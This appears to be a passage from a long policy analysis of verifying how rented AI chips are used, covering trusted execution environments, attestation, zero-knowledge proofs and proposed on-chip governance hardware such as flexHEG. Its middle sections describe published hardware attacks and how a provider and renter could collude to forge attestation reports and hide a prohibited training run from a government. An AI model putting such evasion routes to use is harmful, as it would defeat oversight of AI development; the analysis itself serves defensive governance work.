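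Repeating the same question about an unchanged workload reveals nothing new. If the verdict changes, the provider learns that the workload has changed, and roughly when. The time a checker takes to answer may also reveal something, such as how much data it read, though the checker could avoid this by always answering at a fixed time. Nguyen and Ganapathy excluded such hidden channels from their study and left later researchers to look for them in a checker's code.

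The British Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a system that combines health statistics from England's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute. The system runs only approved scripts, adds up the two sides' figures inside a TEE and hides any result below five. It also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the answers to limit how much one person's record can affect them. At the chosen setting, ε = 1, adding or removing a person changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7. The protection weakens with each question, and after ten the factor could be as high as *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000.

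Noise barely affects a count of thousands of patients, but it would make a verdict on a single workload unreliable. To hide the true verdict to the same degree, the checker would have to give the wrong answer about 27% of the time. Renters will therefore have to rely on strict limits on the questions the checker can be asked.

### Who may change the checker

The parties will eventually have to update the checker, because BIS might alter its threshold after the public comments and researchers will find new ways to disguise workloads. The renter can withhold its decryption keys from a machine running a version it has not approved, so the provider cannot secretly replace a narrow checker with a broader one.

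The provider can still make the new version a condition of service, and its government can require every provider in the country to do the same. A renter halfway through a month-long training run might have little choice but to agree.

This is the main issue in a dispute over Gloria Z's argument, in the June 2026 essay, that privacy and preventing misuse need not conflict. One reader replied that the same case could be made for privacy-preserving systems to keep children off the internet, but that in practice government agencies and others who want surveillance overwhelm the people who care about privacy. Privacy-preserving monitoring differs little from surveillance, so building it makes surveillance much easier to introduce. Another reader objected that companies had spent decades using TEEs to enforce copy protection against their own customers.

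Gloria Z also considers the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes. The disagreement is about whether a checker makes that outcome more likely, and that may depend on what the checker replaces. The seller of an ordinary chatbot can already read its users' messages, so moving the safety checks into a TEE would give those users more privacy than they have now. A renter with a confidential machine currently has no checker, so adding one would introduce inspection that a later law could expand. The objection is therefore stronger for rented chips than for the chatbots that many readers probably had in mind.

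Some limits could make such a law less likely or less harmful. Baker and colleagues would restrict verification to very large amounts of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement. A rental contract could require both sides to sign each version of the checker and give the renter time to finish its work under the old version or remove its data. Both sides could keep a log of every version and every verdict, so that neither could deny what the checker had tested for.

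These terms would bind the renter and the provider but not the provider's government, which could override them. Only a law or a treaty could limit what that government demands, and a foreign company would struggle to enforce either. Attestation would at least show the renter if the checker had changed, and the renter could then stop sending data.

### Proofs that need no protected hardware

Everything so far relies on a working TEE. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but doubts it would withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China. A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the chip vendor. It lets one party prove a statement about secret data, such as "this approved model produced this answer", without revealing the data. Anyone can verify the proof mathematically.

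The main obstacle to using these proofs is the computation they require. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems need thousands of times as much computation as running the model normally. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof for a single word fragment can take up to 15 minutes. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 fragments would take more than ten days. Researchers have also applied such proofs to training, but only to a method that adjusts a small fraction of a model's weights. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that the proofs remained impractical for large language models.

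Jin and colleagues propose a method with less overhead, in which ordinary chips do the training and record hashes of their intermediate results. A TEE later repeats a few randomly chosen parts of the run to check whether the results match. But the method is meant for customers who want to check a provider's work, and it leaves the training exposed to the provider.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar limitation when the renter doesn't own the machine. They hide the data from whoever reads the proof, but the computer producing the proof needs the data in readable form. If that computer belonged to the London provider and had no TEE, the provider could copy the data from its memory. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would prevent this, but Bicakci says it is several orders of magnitude too slow for models of this kind. A zero-knowledge proof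 could therefore replace the checker's signed verdict, but the Jakarta company would still need a TEE to hide its workload from the provider.

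## Published attacks and whom they favour

A checker can satisfy the provider and a TEE can protect the renter only if the chip withstands attacks by anyone who would gain from breaking it. Since autumn 2025, researchers have published several attacks that defeat the TEEs in current servers. Many require physical access to the machine, which the provider has in a rental and the renter doesn't. These attacks therefore threaten the renter's privacy more directly than they threaten an honest provider.

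### The public record

Three physical attacks became public within about a month. WireTap broke the confidentiality of SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, on third-generation Xeon server processors and exposed the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw.

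Battering RAM let an attacker with physical access read and change SGX-protected memory on the same generation of chips, and Intel gave the same answer. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) acknowledges that an overlapping team reported a similar risk to AMD's confidential virtual machines, but says AMD plans no fix.

TEE.fail worked on newer servers, including those with fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors. It let an attacker with physical access extract secret keys from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. In its response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD again declined to provide a fix.

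TEE.fail matters most for AI because it also undermines the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, an attacker with the stolen keys could run AI workloads with no TEE protection. Nvidia's system relies on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so an attacker who can impersonate that machine can mislead people about the GPU without compromising the GPU itself.

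The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that broke the integrity of a fully updated TDX system and also worked against SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the server. The researchers showed that a virtual machine the attacker controlled could pass attestation as a trusted one.

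AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor inside several generations of AMD's EPYC server chips. AMD fixed the flaw even though it considered such an attacker outside the threat model (the attackers a product is supposed to withstand).

Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, also from 2026, let a malicious cloud host gain full access to confidential virtual machines on AMD's EPYC platforms and forge attestation reports.

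In the TDXRay attack, a malicious host could infer sensitive data from Intel's confidential virtual machines by observing how they used shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following the company's guidance. The renter would therefore have to check its own code and every library that code uses.

The vendors repair many software flaws. In May 2026, AMD (2026) fixed flaws affecting SEV-SNP, and in August, Intel (2026) released firmware updates for TDX flaws that it rated high severity. A renter can refuse to send its keys to a machine that lacks the relevant update. But neither company offered an update for the physical attacks of 2025.

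### Who gains from a broken TEE

SecurityWeek wrote of an earlier attack on AMD's chips that the most obvious attacker would be the cloud provider, followed by a state-sponsored attacker, "particularly in its own country". These are the parties a foreign renter hopes a TEE will keep out. The table applies the same reasoning to the other parties in a rental.

| Attacker | What it can reach | Victim | Broken promise |
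|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, or an employee with access to the servers | The machines and the software that hosts the renter | Renter | The workload is private, and the renter's attestation checks are reliable |
| Provider's government, with or without the provider's help | The same, if it can enter the building or compel the provider | Renter | The same |
| Renter alone | Its own virtual machines | Provider | The chips are not put to a prohibited use |
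| Provider alone | The machines and the reports it passes on | Provider's government | The reports about its customers are true |
| Provider and renter together | Everything except the vendor's keys | Government relying on their reports | The chips are not put to a prohibited use |
| Whoever controls the vendor's keys | The means to certify false reports | Anyone who relies on that vendor | Either promise, or both |

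Suppose the London provider wanted to steal the Jakarta company's model. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits easily on one H100. Each of the company's 63 servers might therefore hold a complete copy, and the provider would have to defeat only one. The company's attestation checks might not detect this, because a false report could contain the hash the company expected. The company's key server would then release the decryption keys to a machine that the provider could read.

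The company would have a much harder time deceiving the provider, because it can't touch the servers in London. It could tamper with a similar server of its own in Jakarta, but an honest provider can record the identity of every chip it installs and reject reports from any others. A software flaw is a more realistic worry for the provider, because a renter has full privileges inside its own virtual machine. A renter may be able to use those privileges to exploit one of the flaws in Intel's August advisory, since Intel locates it in the "Trust Domain", its name for a confidential virtual machine. But an honest provider has a strong incentive to install the fix promptly.

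This asymmetry disappears if the provider and the renter work together. They don't need protection from each other, and between them they have the machines and the workload. The online retailer that wanted 1,000 H100s for its recommender system would pay about $41 million a year at the Jakarta price in Amazon's list. If the retailer actually wanted to train a language model, a dishonest provider could earn that money by helping to produce a false attestation, and the published physical attacks cost very little by comparison. The false attestation would deceive the US government, which would be relying on it to apply its exemption.

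A provider could also mislead the government without the renter's knowledge, for instance by replacing a "prohibited" verdict to keep a customer.

Hiding a large workload is harder than stealing a model in one respect, because the thief needs to break into only one server while the conspirators need a convincing report for every chip they use. A government could register the chips' identities and demand a separate report from each, which would make it harder to pass off one compromised machine as a whole cluster. A determined provider could still tamper with many machines.

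The hardware gives an honest provider fairly good evidence about a distant renter. It protects the renter less well against the provider, and it gives a government very little assurance if the provider and renter may be colluding.

### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel says it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Against attackers with physical access, the encryption provides some confidentiality but does not guarantee that data are unaltered or up to date. Stronger protection exists, but servers do without it. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on a blog post about TEE.fail, early TEEs had to encrypt no more than 256 megabytes of memory, while a modern server may have terabytes and the stronger method would slow it down considerably.

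The vendors also had a different attacker in mind. Gloria Z says the original purpose was to stop hostile software, including software run by a system administrator, and that cameras and locked cages would normally deter tampering with the hardware. Another reader of the same post, Rob Stubbs, argues that a processor can hardly protect an entire server from physical attack, which would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in the specialised devices that banks and others use to guard cryptographic keys.

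The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees with the exclusion. In his post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he accepts that the attacker needs physical access to the machine, but argues that TEEs are meant to withstand exactly such an attacker. TEEs are supposed to separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, and the company that runs the chip can open the server.

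The vendors have a reasonable engineering case and have published the limits of their products, but Schneier's objection seems decisive for a renter whose main fear is the provider. Customers may also hear something quite different from what the vendors say. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a security guide from the American research institute RAND, repeats a seriously misleading claim by the digital-asset firm Vaultody that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

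AMD also excludes some software attacks. In its response titled *TDXRay*, AMD treats the techniques in that study as known and out of scope, as it does in *SNPeek*, its response to similar research on its own chips. This exclusion is harder to defend, because a malicious host can use these techniques without opening the server. Stefan Gast, one of the researchers behind the earlier attack that SecurityWeek covered, pointed out that attacks from an untrusted host are exactly what AMD's and Intel's technologies are meant to prevent.

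A vendor can still fix an attack that it considers out of scope. AMD released its EPYC server fixes for the 2026 firmware flaw in November and December 2025, roughly eight to nine months before it published the advisory. AMD could fix that flaw by replacing the firmware, but stronger memory encryption would probably require new chips and reduce speed somewhat.

### Guarded sites and third-party custody

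Until then, the usual advice is to keep attackers away from the machines. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* recommends restricting access to the servers. Intel says anyone relying on a TEE should understand how well its location is protected.

Locks and cameras protect against outsiders and dishonest employees, but they do little against the provider, which owns the cameras and employs the guards. Even if an inspector certified the site once a year, the provider could open a server the next day.

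Having an independent company guard the servers would do more. The company could hold the keys to the cage, watch every repair and keep a record of the chips inside. Unlike the trusted third party that EnGarde was designed to replace, it would not have to read the renter's code. The arrangement could help both sides, because a company that stopped the provider from stealing the model would also stop the provider and the renter from tampering with the reports.

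The guard would have to supervise every repair, since a news report that Schneier quotes calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack" and an unsupervised repair might be long enough to carry it out. Supervision would have to begin before the servers reached the building, because Gloria Z warns that a state may have physical access in advance. The guard in London would also be subject to British law, and a renter who feared the British government would want to know whether a court could order the guard to open the cage. A site in a third country might help, but that country's government could then compel the guard.

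The renter also needs to know that its workload is running inside the cage. SC Media reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a connection intended for a legitimate server could end at a compromised one without the customer noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected products including Meta's Private Processing. Intel's partial answer is that a platform's owner can use certificates to show which machines it controls. At a guarded site, the guard would have to confirm that those machines were in the cage, and the renter's software would have to reject any others.

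Hiring a guard could be worthwhile for a billion-dollar contract. A university laboratory renting one server for a week could hardly afford its own, though it could choose a provider that already had one. No guard can stop an attack like Fabricked, because the provider can carry it out without entering the room.

### What newer chips improve

Newer processors have made some of the attacks harder. Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips have a mode that checks memory integrity, which Intel says provides additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel also lists both generations as affected by TEE.fail. DDRop demonstrated two of its results on TDX, including reading a victim's memory, only in TDX's default mode.

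AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which restricts what the host can see of encrypted memory. AMD presents the feature as a response to some of the leaks it considers out of scope. TEE.fail reports that its attack works even with Ciphertext Hiding.

*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. This will eventually retire the technology that WireTap and Battering RAM broke, but TEE.fail and DDRop work against TDX.

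Physical protection may also improve. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. The article's example is a chip from AMD's Versal family, which is separate from the EPYC processors attacked above, so it is not yet evidence that AMD's cloud servers will get the same protection. Tamper-resistant enclosures around whole servers are another possibility.

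Gloria Z thinks the security problems are numerous but fixable, and expects AI to speed up both finding and fixing flaws. The record supports this for firmware and other software, but is less encouraging for physical attacks. Newer chips have closed some routes, but researchers have found others. Providers also keep servers for years, so a renter may get an older processor long after a safer one goes on sale. Renters should ask which processor they will get and check the answer against the attestation report.

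### Trust in the vendor's keys

The renter would depend on the chip's vendor even if nobody could break the chip. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify the keys that sign attestation reports could, in principle, produce valid reports for any software without a chip. The renter's checks would all pass, and the renter would send its decryption keys to an unprotected machine.

The vendor's signature on firmware is just as important. AMD disclosed a flaw in how its processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. An attacker with administrator access could load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine. AMD released a fix, and renters can confirm through attestation that it is installed. But someone who controlled AMD's signing key could load malicious microcode without such a flaw, because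 the processor would accept it as genuine.

The vendor still influences which machines pass attestation after the sale. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how Intel adds newly signed components to the set that customers should trust when it fixes a flaw.

None of the attacks described here involved a vendor knowingly certifying a false report, and a vendor caught doing so would probably lose a great deal of business. The risk depends on who could force a vendor to act against its customers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If the London provider were also American, the US government might be able to put pressure on both the provider and the vendors. A renter that feared the US government would then gain little from their being separate companies. An American official checking a foreign provider might be reassured that the vendors are American.

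Gloria Z thinks that relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable for a treaty. Adding a vendor from another country helps only if its evidence is independent. A server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU already produces reports signed by two companies, but TEE.fail showed that a failure on the processor side can undermine the GPU's attestation too. The parties would need two systems that could each detect false evidence from the other, and the renter would have to accept the added risk of a leak.

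Several measures could make the keys harder to abuse. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more parties and adding defences that make false reports easier to spot. One such defence might be a public log of every certificate a vendor issues, where an unexplained entry would attract attention. Another suggestion is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny, random manufacturing differences. Nobody could simply invent an identity, because each one is tied to a physical object. But somebody still has to record which identities belong to genuine chips, and the other parties have to trust that record or help make it.

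### Open security chips

A renter cannot check for itself whether a chip protects keys and memory as the vendor says, because most of the design is secret. Gloria Z considers this the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance. Letting an auditor into the factory would help only those who trust the auditor.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are attempts to open part of the hardware to inspection. Both are published designs for a root of trust, the small component that starts first, protects the chip's identity and begins the chain of measurements. OpenTitan can be a separate security chip, while Caliptra is designed to be built into larger data-centre chips. AMD and Nvidia were among Caliptra's founders. Anyone can search these designs for mistakes or hidden functions, and some open security designs are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open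 silicon before seeing companies support projects like these, and notes that other security-critical technology, including encryption methods and operating-system kernels, has become public in a similar way.

An open root of trust would make a backdoor there harder to hide. It would not have stopped TEE.fail or DDRop, which defeated the protection of the server's main memory. The processor around the root of trust provides that protection, and its design can remain secret even if the root of trust is open.

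A published design also doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Inspecting a finished chip's circuits usually destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine a sample but not the chips it will use. Gloria Z acknowledges that manufacturing and supply chains remain opaque. If the vendor still certifies the keys, it could certify a false one even for a chip with a fully open design.

Commercial demand may bring some of the missing openness, because companies that sell private AI services need to convince customers that the services are private. But Gloria Z thinks a company gains little extra from making its product withstand a hostile state. The governments and renters who need that level of protection would probably have to pay for it themselves.

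## Designs that build the check into the chip

Some researchers propose designing hardware around the needs of governments and treaties instead of relying on commercial TEEs. Their hardware-enabled governance mechanisms are features built into or around AI chips that report on or restrict how people use them. Most of these mechanisms are still only proposals, and their designers usually had the chips' owner in mind rather than a tenant.

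### Chips that need permission to keep working

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, that the chip had a current operating licence. The chip would not run if either check failed. The report calls this approach on-chip governance and points out that much of the technology is already in use. For example, iPhones block the installation of unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

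CNAS would use the hardware for verification and licensing. For verification, a chip's user would use a TEE to help prove a claim about a training run, such as how much computing it took. Licensing would give a regulator some leverage if the owner acquired the chip illegally or the user refuses a legally required check.

Such a licence works like a software subscription. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a signed key that expires, and the chip verifies the signature itself. This is called offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to whoever issues the keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance, so the Jakarta company's 500 chips would do the work of five. Intel On Demand already unlocks processor features in a similar way.

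A more elaborate design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads the lock over the whole chip. Thousands of small blocks each control a piece of circuitry that the chip cannot do without. Each block counts down a usage allowance and stops its circuit when the allowance reaches zero. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but the blocks have no common shield around them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against physical attack.

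A licence is a crude way to rule out prohibited use because it controls only whether a chip runs, not what it runs. A regulator could renew licences only for owners who supplied evidence of good behaviour, but that evidence would have to come from another source, probably a TEE. CNAS estimated that leading firms could harden the technology against physical attack in 18 months to 4 years. It suggested starting with licences in firmware, then making chips tamper-evident (so that an attack leaves lasting traces), and working towards tamper-proofing.

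### A second processor in a sealed box

A more ambitious proposal, flexHEG, puts an independent checker next to each AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned their work.

The design has two main parts. The Guarantee Processor is a small computer that monitors the AI chip, checks the chip's activity against a set of rules and signs the result. The Secure Enclosure is a protective casing around the chip and the processor. The Guarantee Processor might certify that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce a rule by stopping the chip, though this is optional.

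The Guarantee Processor is the agreed checker from earlier sections, moved to separate hardware. A checker in a TEE shares a large, very fast processor of secret design with the workload, whereas a Guarantee Processor could be much smaller and slower, and its makers could publish its design without revealing anything about the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that it should ideally be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It could then recompute random samples of the chip's results to check whether the chip had done the work the user declared.

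They compare four ways of adding these functions to AI hardware.

| Route | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build them into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and best access to data | Needs the chip designer's help and takes years |
| Add or replace a part on existing hardware | Outside firms could do much of the work | Easier for an attacker to separate from the chip |
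| Change the firmware | Needs no new parts | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and outsiders may struggle to audit it |
| Run software in a TEE | Quickest | Has the weaknesses of the TEE, and the owner can simply run other software |

Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest data-centre projects, but the first route could not meet that date. They roughly estimated that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Protected chips would therefore displace the others 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. If one started in December 2026, that would happen between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

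### How strong the enclosure has to be

The enclosure is meant to fix the main weakness of current TEEs, which is that the company holding the machine can attack it. Petrie and Aarne describe two kinds. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine mesh of conducting wire in its walls, and immediately wipes the secret keys if it detects a breach. It can also destroy the AI chip.

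Tamper evidence may be enough for a government. To hide a large training run, a dishonest owner would have to open many enclosures, and an inspector would need to find only a few of the opened ones. A renter needs more, because its model may already have been stolen by the time anyone finds a broken seal. The Jakarta company would therefore want tamper-responsive enclosures, which are harder to build.

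Heat makes an AI chip harder to seal, because a modern one can give off 1,200 watts and the enclosure has to let the heat out without letting a probe in. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but nobody could replace a failed part without opening the enclosure. The designers could include spare chips, at some cost.

Strong enclosures exist for smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and a firm called Private Machines were selling four products with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably compromise even the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to accept weaker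 security and simpler rules.

### Watching everything that enters the chip

FlexHEG could examine the computation itself, whereas attestation only identifies a program. In what Petrie and Aarne call the Interlock design, all data and instructions must pass through a component called the Interlock before reaching the AI chip. The Guarantee Processor has direct access to the Interlock, so it can treat the chip as a black box.

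The Interlock could also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. On an H100, the direct links to other GPUs carry up to 900 billion bytes a second, so encrypting them would take

900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second

or about 3% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Encrypting only the slower connection to the rest of the server would take about 0.5%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits might do better.

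The quickest way to build an Interlock may be to replace the network card, which handles traffic between servers. Cloud companies can already swap this part, and Amazon has put its own cards in Nvidia's rack-scale systems. But GPUs in the same server exchange most of their data without using the network card. To cover that traffic, the card would have to read the GPU's memory directly, and Nvidia's confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from doing so. Petrie and Aarne say Nvidia may have to change this. A foreign renter might object, because the block helps keep the provider out of the GPU's memory.

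The most detailed example of what an Interlock could do is counting the operations that went into a model. A simple running total would overcount when chips send results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it counts its own operations twice and gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

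In the proposed solution, each Interlock keeps a list with a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data, and attaches the list to everything it sends. When an Interlock receives a list, it adds any chips missing from its own and keeps the higher count for any chip on both lists. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list of the Jakarta company's 500 chips would take up about 14 kilobytes, and a list of a million chips about 28 megabytes.

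At the end of the toxicity model's training, the Interlock could add up the 500 counts, find 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and sign a statement that the total was below 10<sup>24</sup>. A checker in a TEE has to find the real model and training data among the renter's files to do the same calculation. The Interlock would not have to find them, but it would need an accurate way to measure the operations on each chip, which this example assumes it has.

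The results of an earlier training run elsewhere could also enter the cluster labelled as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect the incoming data and approve its hash, or that the device could accept only data whose hash was recorded, say, three months earlier. With that three-month wait and a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run, building up to ten times that amount in stages would take more than two years.

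The Jakarta company would probably prefer the delay to an auditor, who would have to read at least some of its molecules. It could publish a hash of its dataset in March and start training in June, and nobody would learn anything about the molecules. The delay would be impractical for a company whose data changes every day, although the scheme would allow small amounts of unexplained data.

Petrie and Aarne consider several methods for rules that go beyond counting. Developers could declare each mathematical operation for the device to verify, or write their software in a restricted framework that excludes forbidden operations. A language model inside the protected hardware could also check the code and activity records for attempts at disguise, but this would reintroduce the false alarms that come with any check based on guesswork. None of the methods could distinguish drug research from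 weapons research when the computation is the same.

### Keeping the device from spying on its owner

A processor that sees everything entering an AI chip would be well suited to spying. The flexHEG requirements therefore rule out back doors for surveillance or control, and outsiders must be able to verify that there are none. The design and the rules would be open source, so the owner could read what the device can report. Auditors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and colleagues also keep the tamper response separate from the Guarantee Processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely.

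People may still distrust a design after it is published. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of putting subtle weaknesses into two public American encryption standards. Flaws in a physical casing could be even harder to spot.

For countries that distrust each other, they propose duplicating the protections. Two rival blocs would each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the outputs differed. One bloc's enclosure could also fit inside the other's. If one set of protections added 5% to the cost, two might add 10%. Other countries could trust the result as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding, so the design might suit a renter in Indonesia well.

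The rules will also need to change over time. Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if a set number of named parties have signed it, with more signatures required for bigger changes. Petrie and colleagues add that the device could require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and stop the chip if the owner didn't install them. If the rules were open, an owner could see that a new version was more intrusive, but couldn't refuse it and keep using the chip.

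### What the designs repair, and what exists

FlexHEG addresses more of the weaknesses of current TEEs than licensing does, but almost entirely on paper.

| Weakness of current TEEs | Licences and a security module | FlexHEG | What exists in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider can open the machine | Tamper evidence first, tamper-proofing later | An enclosure that records or reacts to a breach | Enclosures for small security devices |
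| The vendor's keys can certify a false report | Not addressed, and whoever issues licences gains power | Open designs, updates with several signatures, processors from rival makers | Open designs for roots of trust |
| Attested code may break the rules | Not addressed by a licence alone | The device checks the computation | A prototype that measures power use |
| Some computing may escape the checks | Reaches only chips with the module | Counts work across connected chips, but only those with the device | Nothing comparable |

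The power-measuring prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention is the only published working piece of flexHEG. Other experiments have shown that power readings can help identify the kind of workload, but the prototype falls far short of an Interlock inside a sealed box. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have worked on the software route, using the keys in existing chips to sign a record of how a model was trained. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that nobody had fabricated flexHEG or Petrie's distributed off-switch, or tested either against physical attack, and no later publication reports a complete device.

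The shortest of the CNAS estimates, 18 months, ran out in the summer of 2025. The estimate may still have been right, because it depended on leading chip firms putting serious effort into the work. The lapse suggests that the firms have had little reason to make that effort.

### When the suspect is a tenant

FlexHEG's designers mostly imagine a company or state that owns its chips and wants to prove something about them. In a rental, the provider owns the chips but the renter is the one suspected of prohibited use, which changes who benefits from each part of the design.

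The enclosure helps the renter most, because the published physical attacks mainly threaten the renter's privacy and a good enclosure would stop most of them. It would also make it harder for a provider and a renter to work together to deceive a government.

A lapsed licence, however, can hurt a renter that has done nothing wrong. If the London provider's licences lapsed during a dispute with a regulator, the Jakarta company's training run would stop. If the company were the offender, the provider could cut it off without any special hardware. Licences therefore add little to the provider's control over its tenants, but they give a government control over the provider and, through it, every tenant.

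The Guarantee Processor is the most awkward part for a renter. It has to see the renter's data in readable form to check a computation, so the renter must trust one more component. Petrie and Aarne say that the device's owner could choose whether to show its certificates to anyone. In a rental, the provider would make that choice, even though the certificates describe the renter's work. Governments, manufacturers or the provider might sign updates, but the design gives the renter no say in approving them.

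A contract could correct some of this by giving the renter a copy of every certificate and a say over which ones the provider passes on. The renter's key server could also check which rules the device was running and withhold the decryption keys if it didn't recognise them. But if updates were compulsory every three months, a six-month training run would go through at least one, and by then the renter's data would already be on the device.

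Many renters would probably accept a device that only counted operations. FlexHEG's flexibility appeals to governments but is a drawback for renters, because an update could allow the same hardware to read their data.

The device would also have to keep each tenant's use separate. The counting scheme begins by switching each chip off and on again, which clears its memory and starts a new count. Each rental would therefore have its own count, but the device wouldn't identify the customer, so somebody would have to match each count to a name using the provider's records.

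### Two attempts to rate the designs

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, published two studies in 2026 that rate proposals like these. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April) covers 20 mechanisms in or around the hardware, and *Beyond Training* (September) covers 20 that apply when people use a finished model. Both sort the mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rate each on a four-point scale. When the evidence conflicts, Ansari chooses the more pessimistic rating.

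| Mechanism | Study | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | April | Currently deployable |
| Software that checks a chip's location | April | Near-term |
| Attesting a workload with TEEs | April | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG certificates | April | Requires R&D |
| Government-controlled approval keys for training runs | April | Speculative |
| Attesting inference inside a TEE | September | Near-term |

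In the September study, "near-term" means roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" means roughly five to ten. TEEs rate higher there than in the April study partly because the task is easier. A company can attest a finished model on a few chips, whereas a frontier training run may involve thousands. The April study's lower rating was also based partly on reports that Nvidia's confidential mode could not yet protect several GPUs together. Newer Nvidia systems can, which weakens that reason for the lower rating, although protecting traffic between servers remains difficult.

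The ratings are one researcher's judgement. For the September study, a second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With only seven mechanisms, neither figure is very informative.

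*Beyond Training* also assesses which actors each mechanism would stop. It classifies actors by three levels of capability, the highest being a state, and four roles: the model's developer, the deployer who runs it, the user, and someone who modifies it by further training. It rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level deployer and the other three, including TEE attestation, as only partly adequate. A state can run models on its own machines, where a cloud company can't filter or record their use, and it might be able to compromise the keys behind attestation.

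This result is too pessimistic for a rental with an honest provider, because the renter's model runs on machines the renter doesn't control. It fits much better when a state controls the provider or when the provider and renter are working together. The grid's broad pattern is also more believable than any single cell, because at least one rating is odd. The grid rates TEE attestation as adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against one of low capability, though anything that stops the stronger opponent should also stop the weaker one.

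The April study recommends tamper evidence of the kind nuclear inspectors use for hardware that has to withstand a state. It argues that even a state could hardly tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, so the bigger danger is a flaw inserted at the factory that affects them all. This advice makes sense for a treaty but is less useful to a renter worried about theft.

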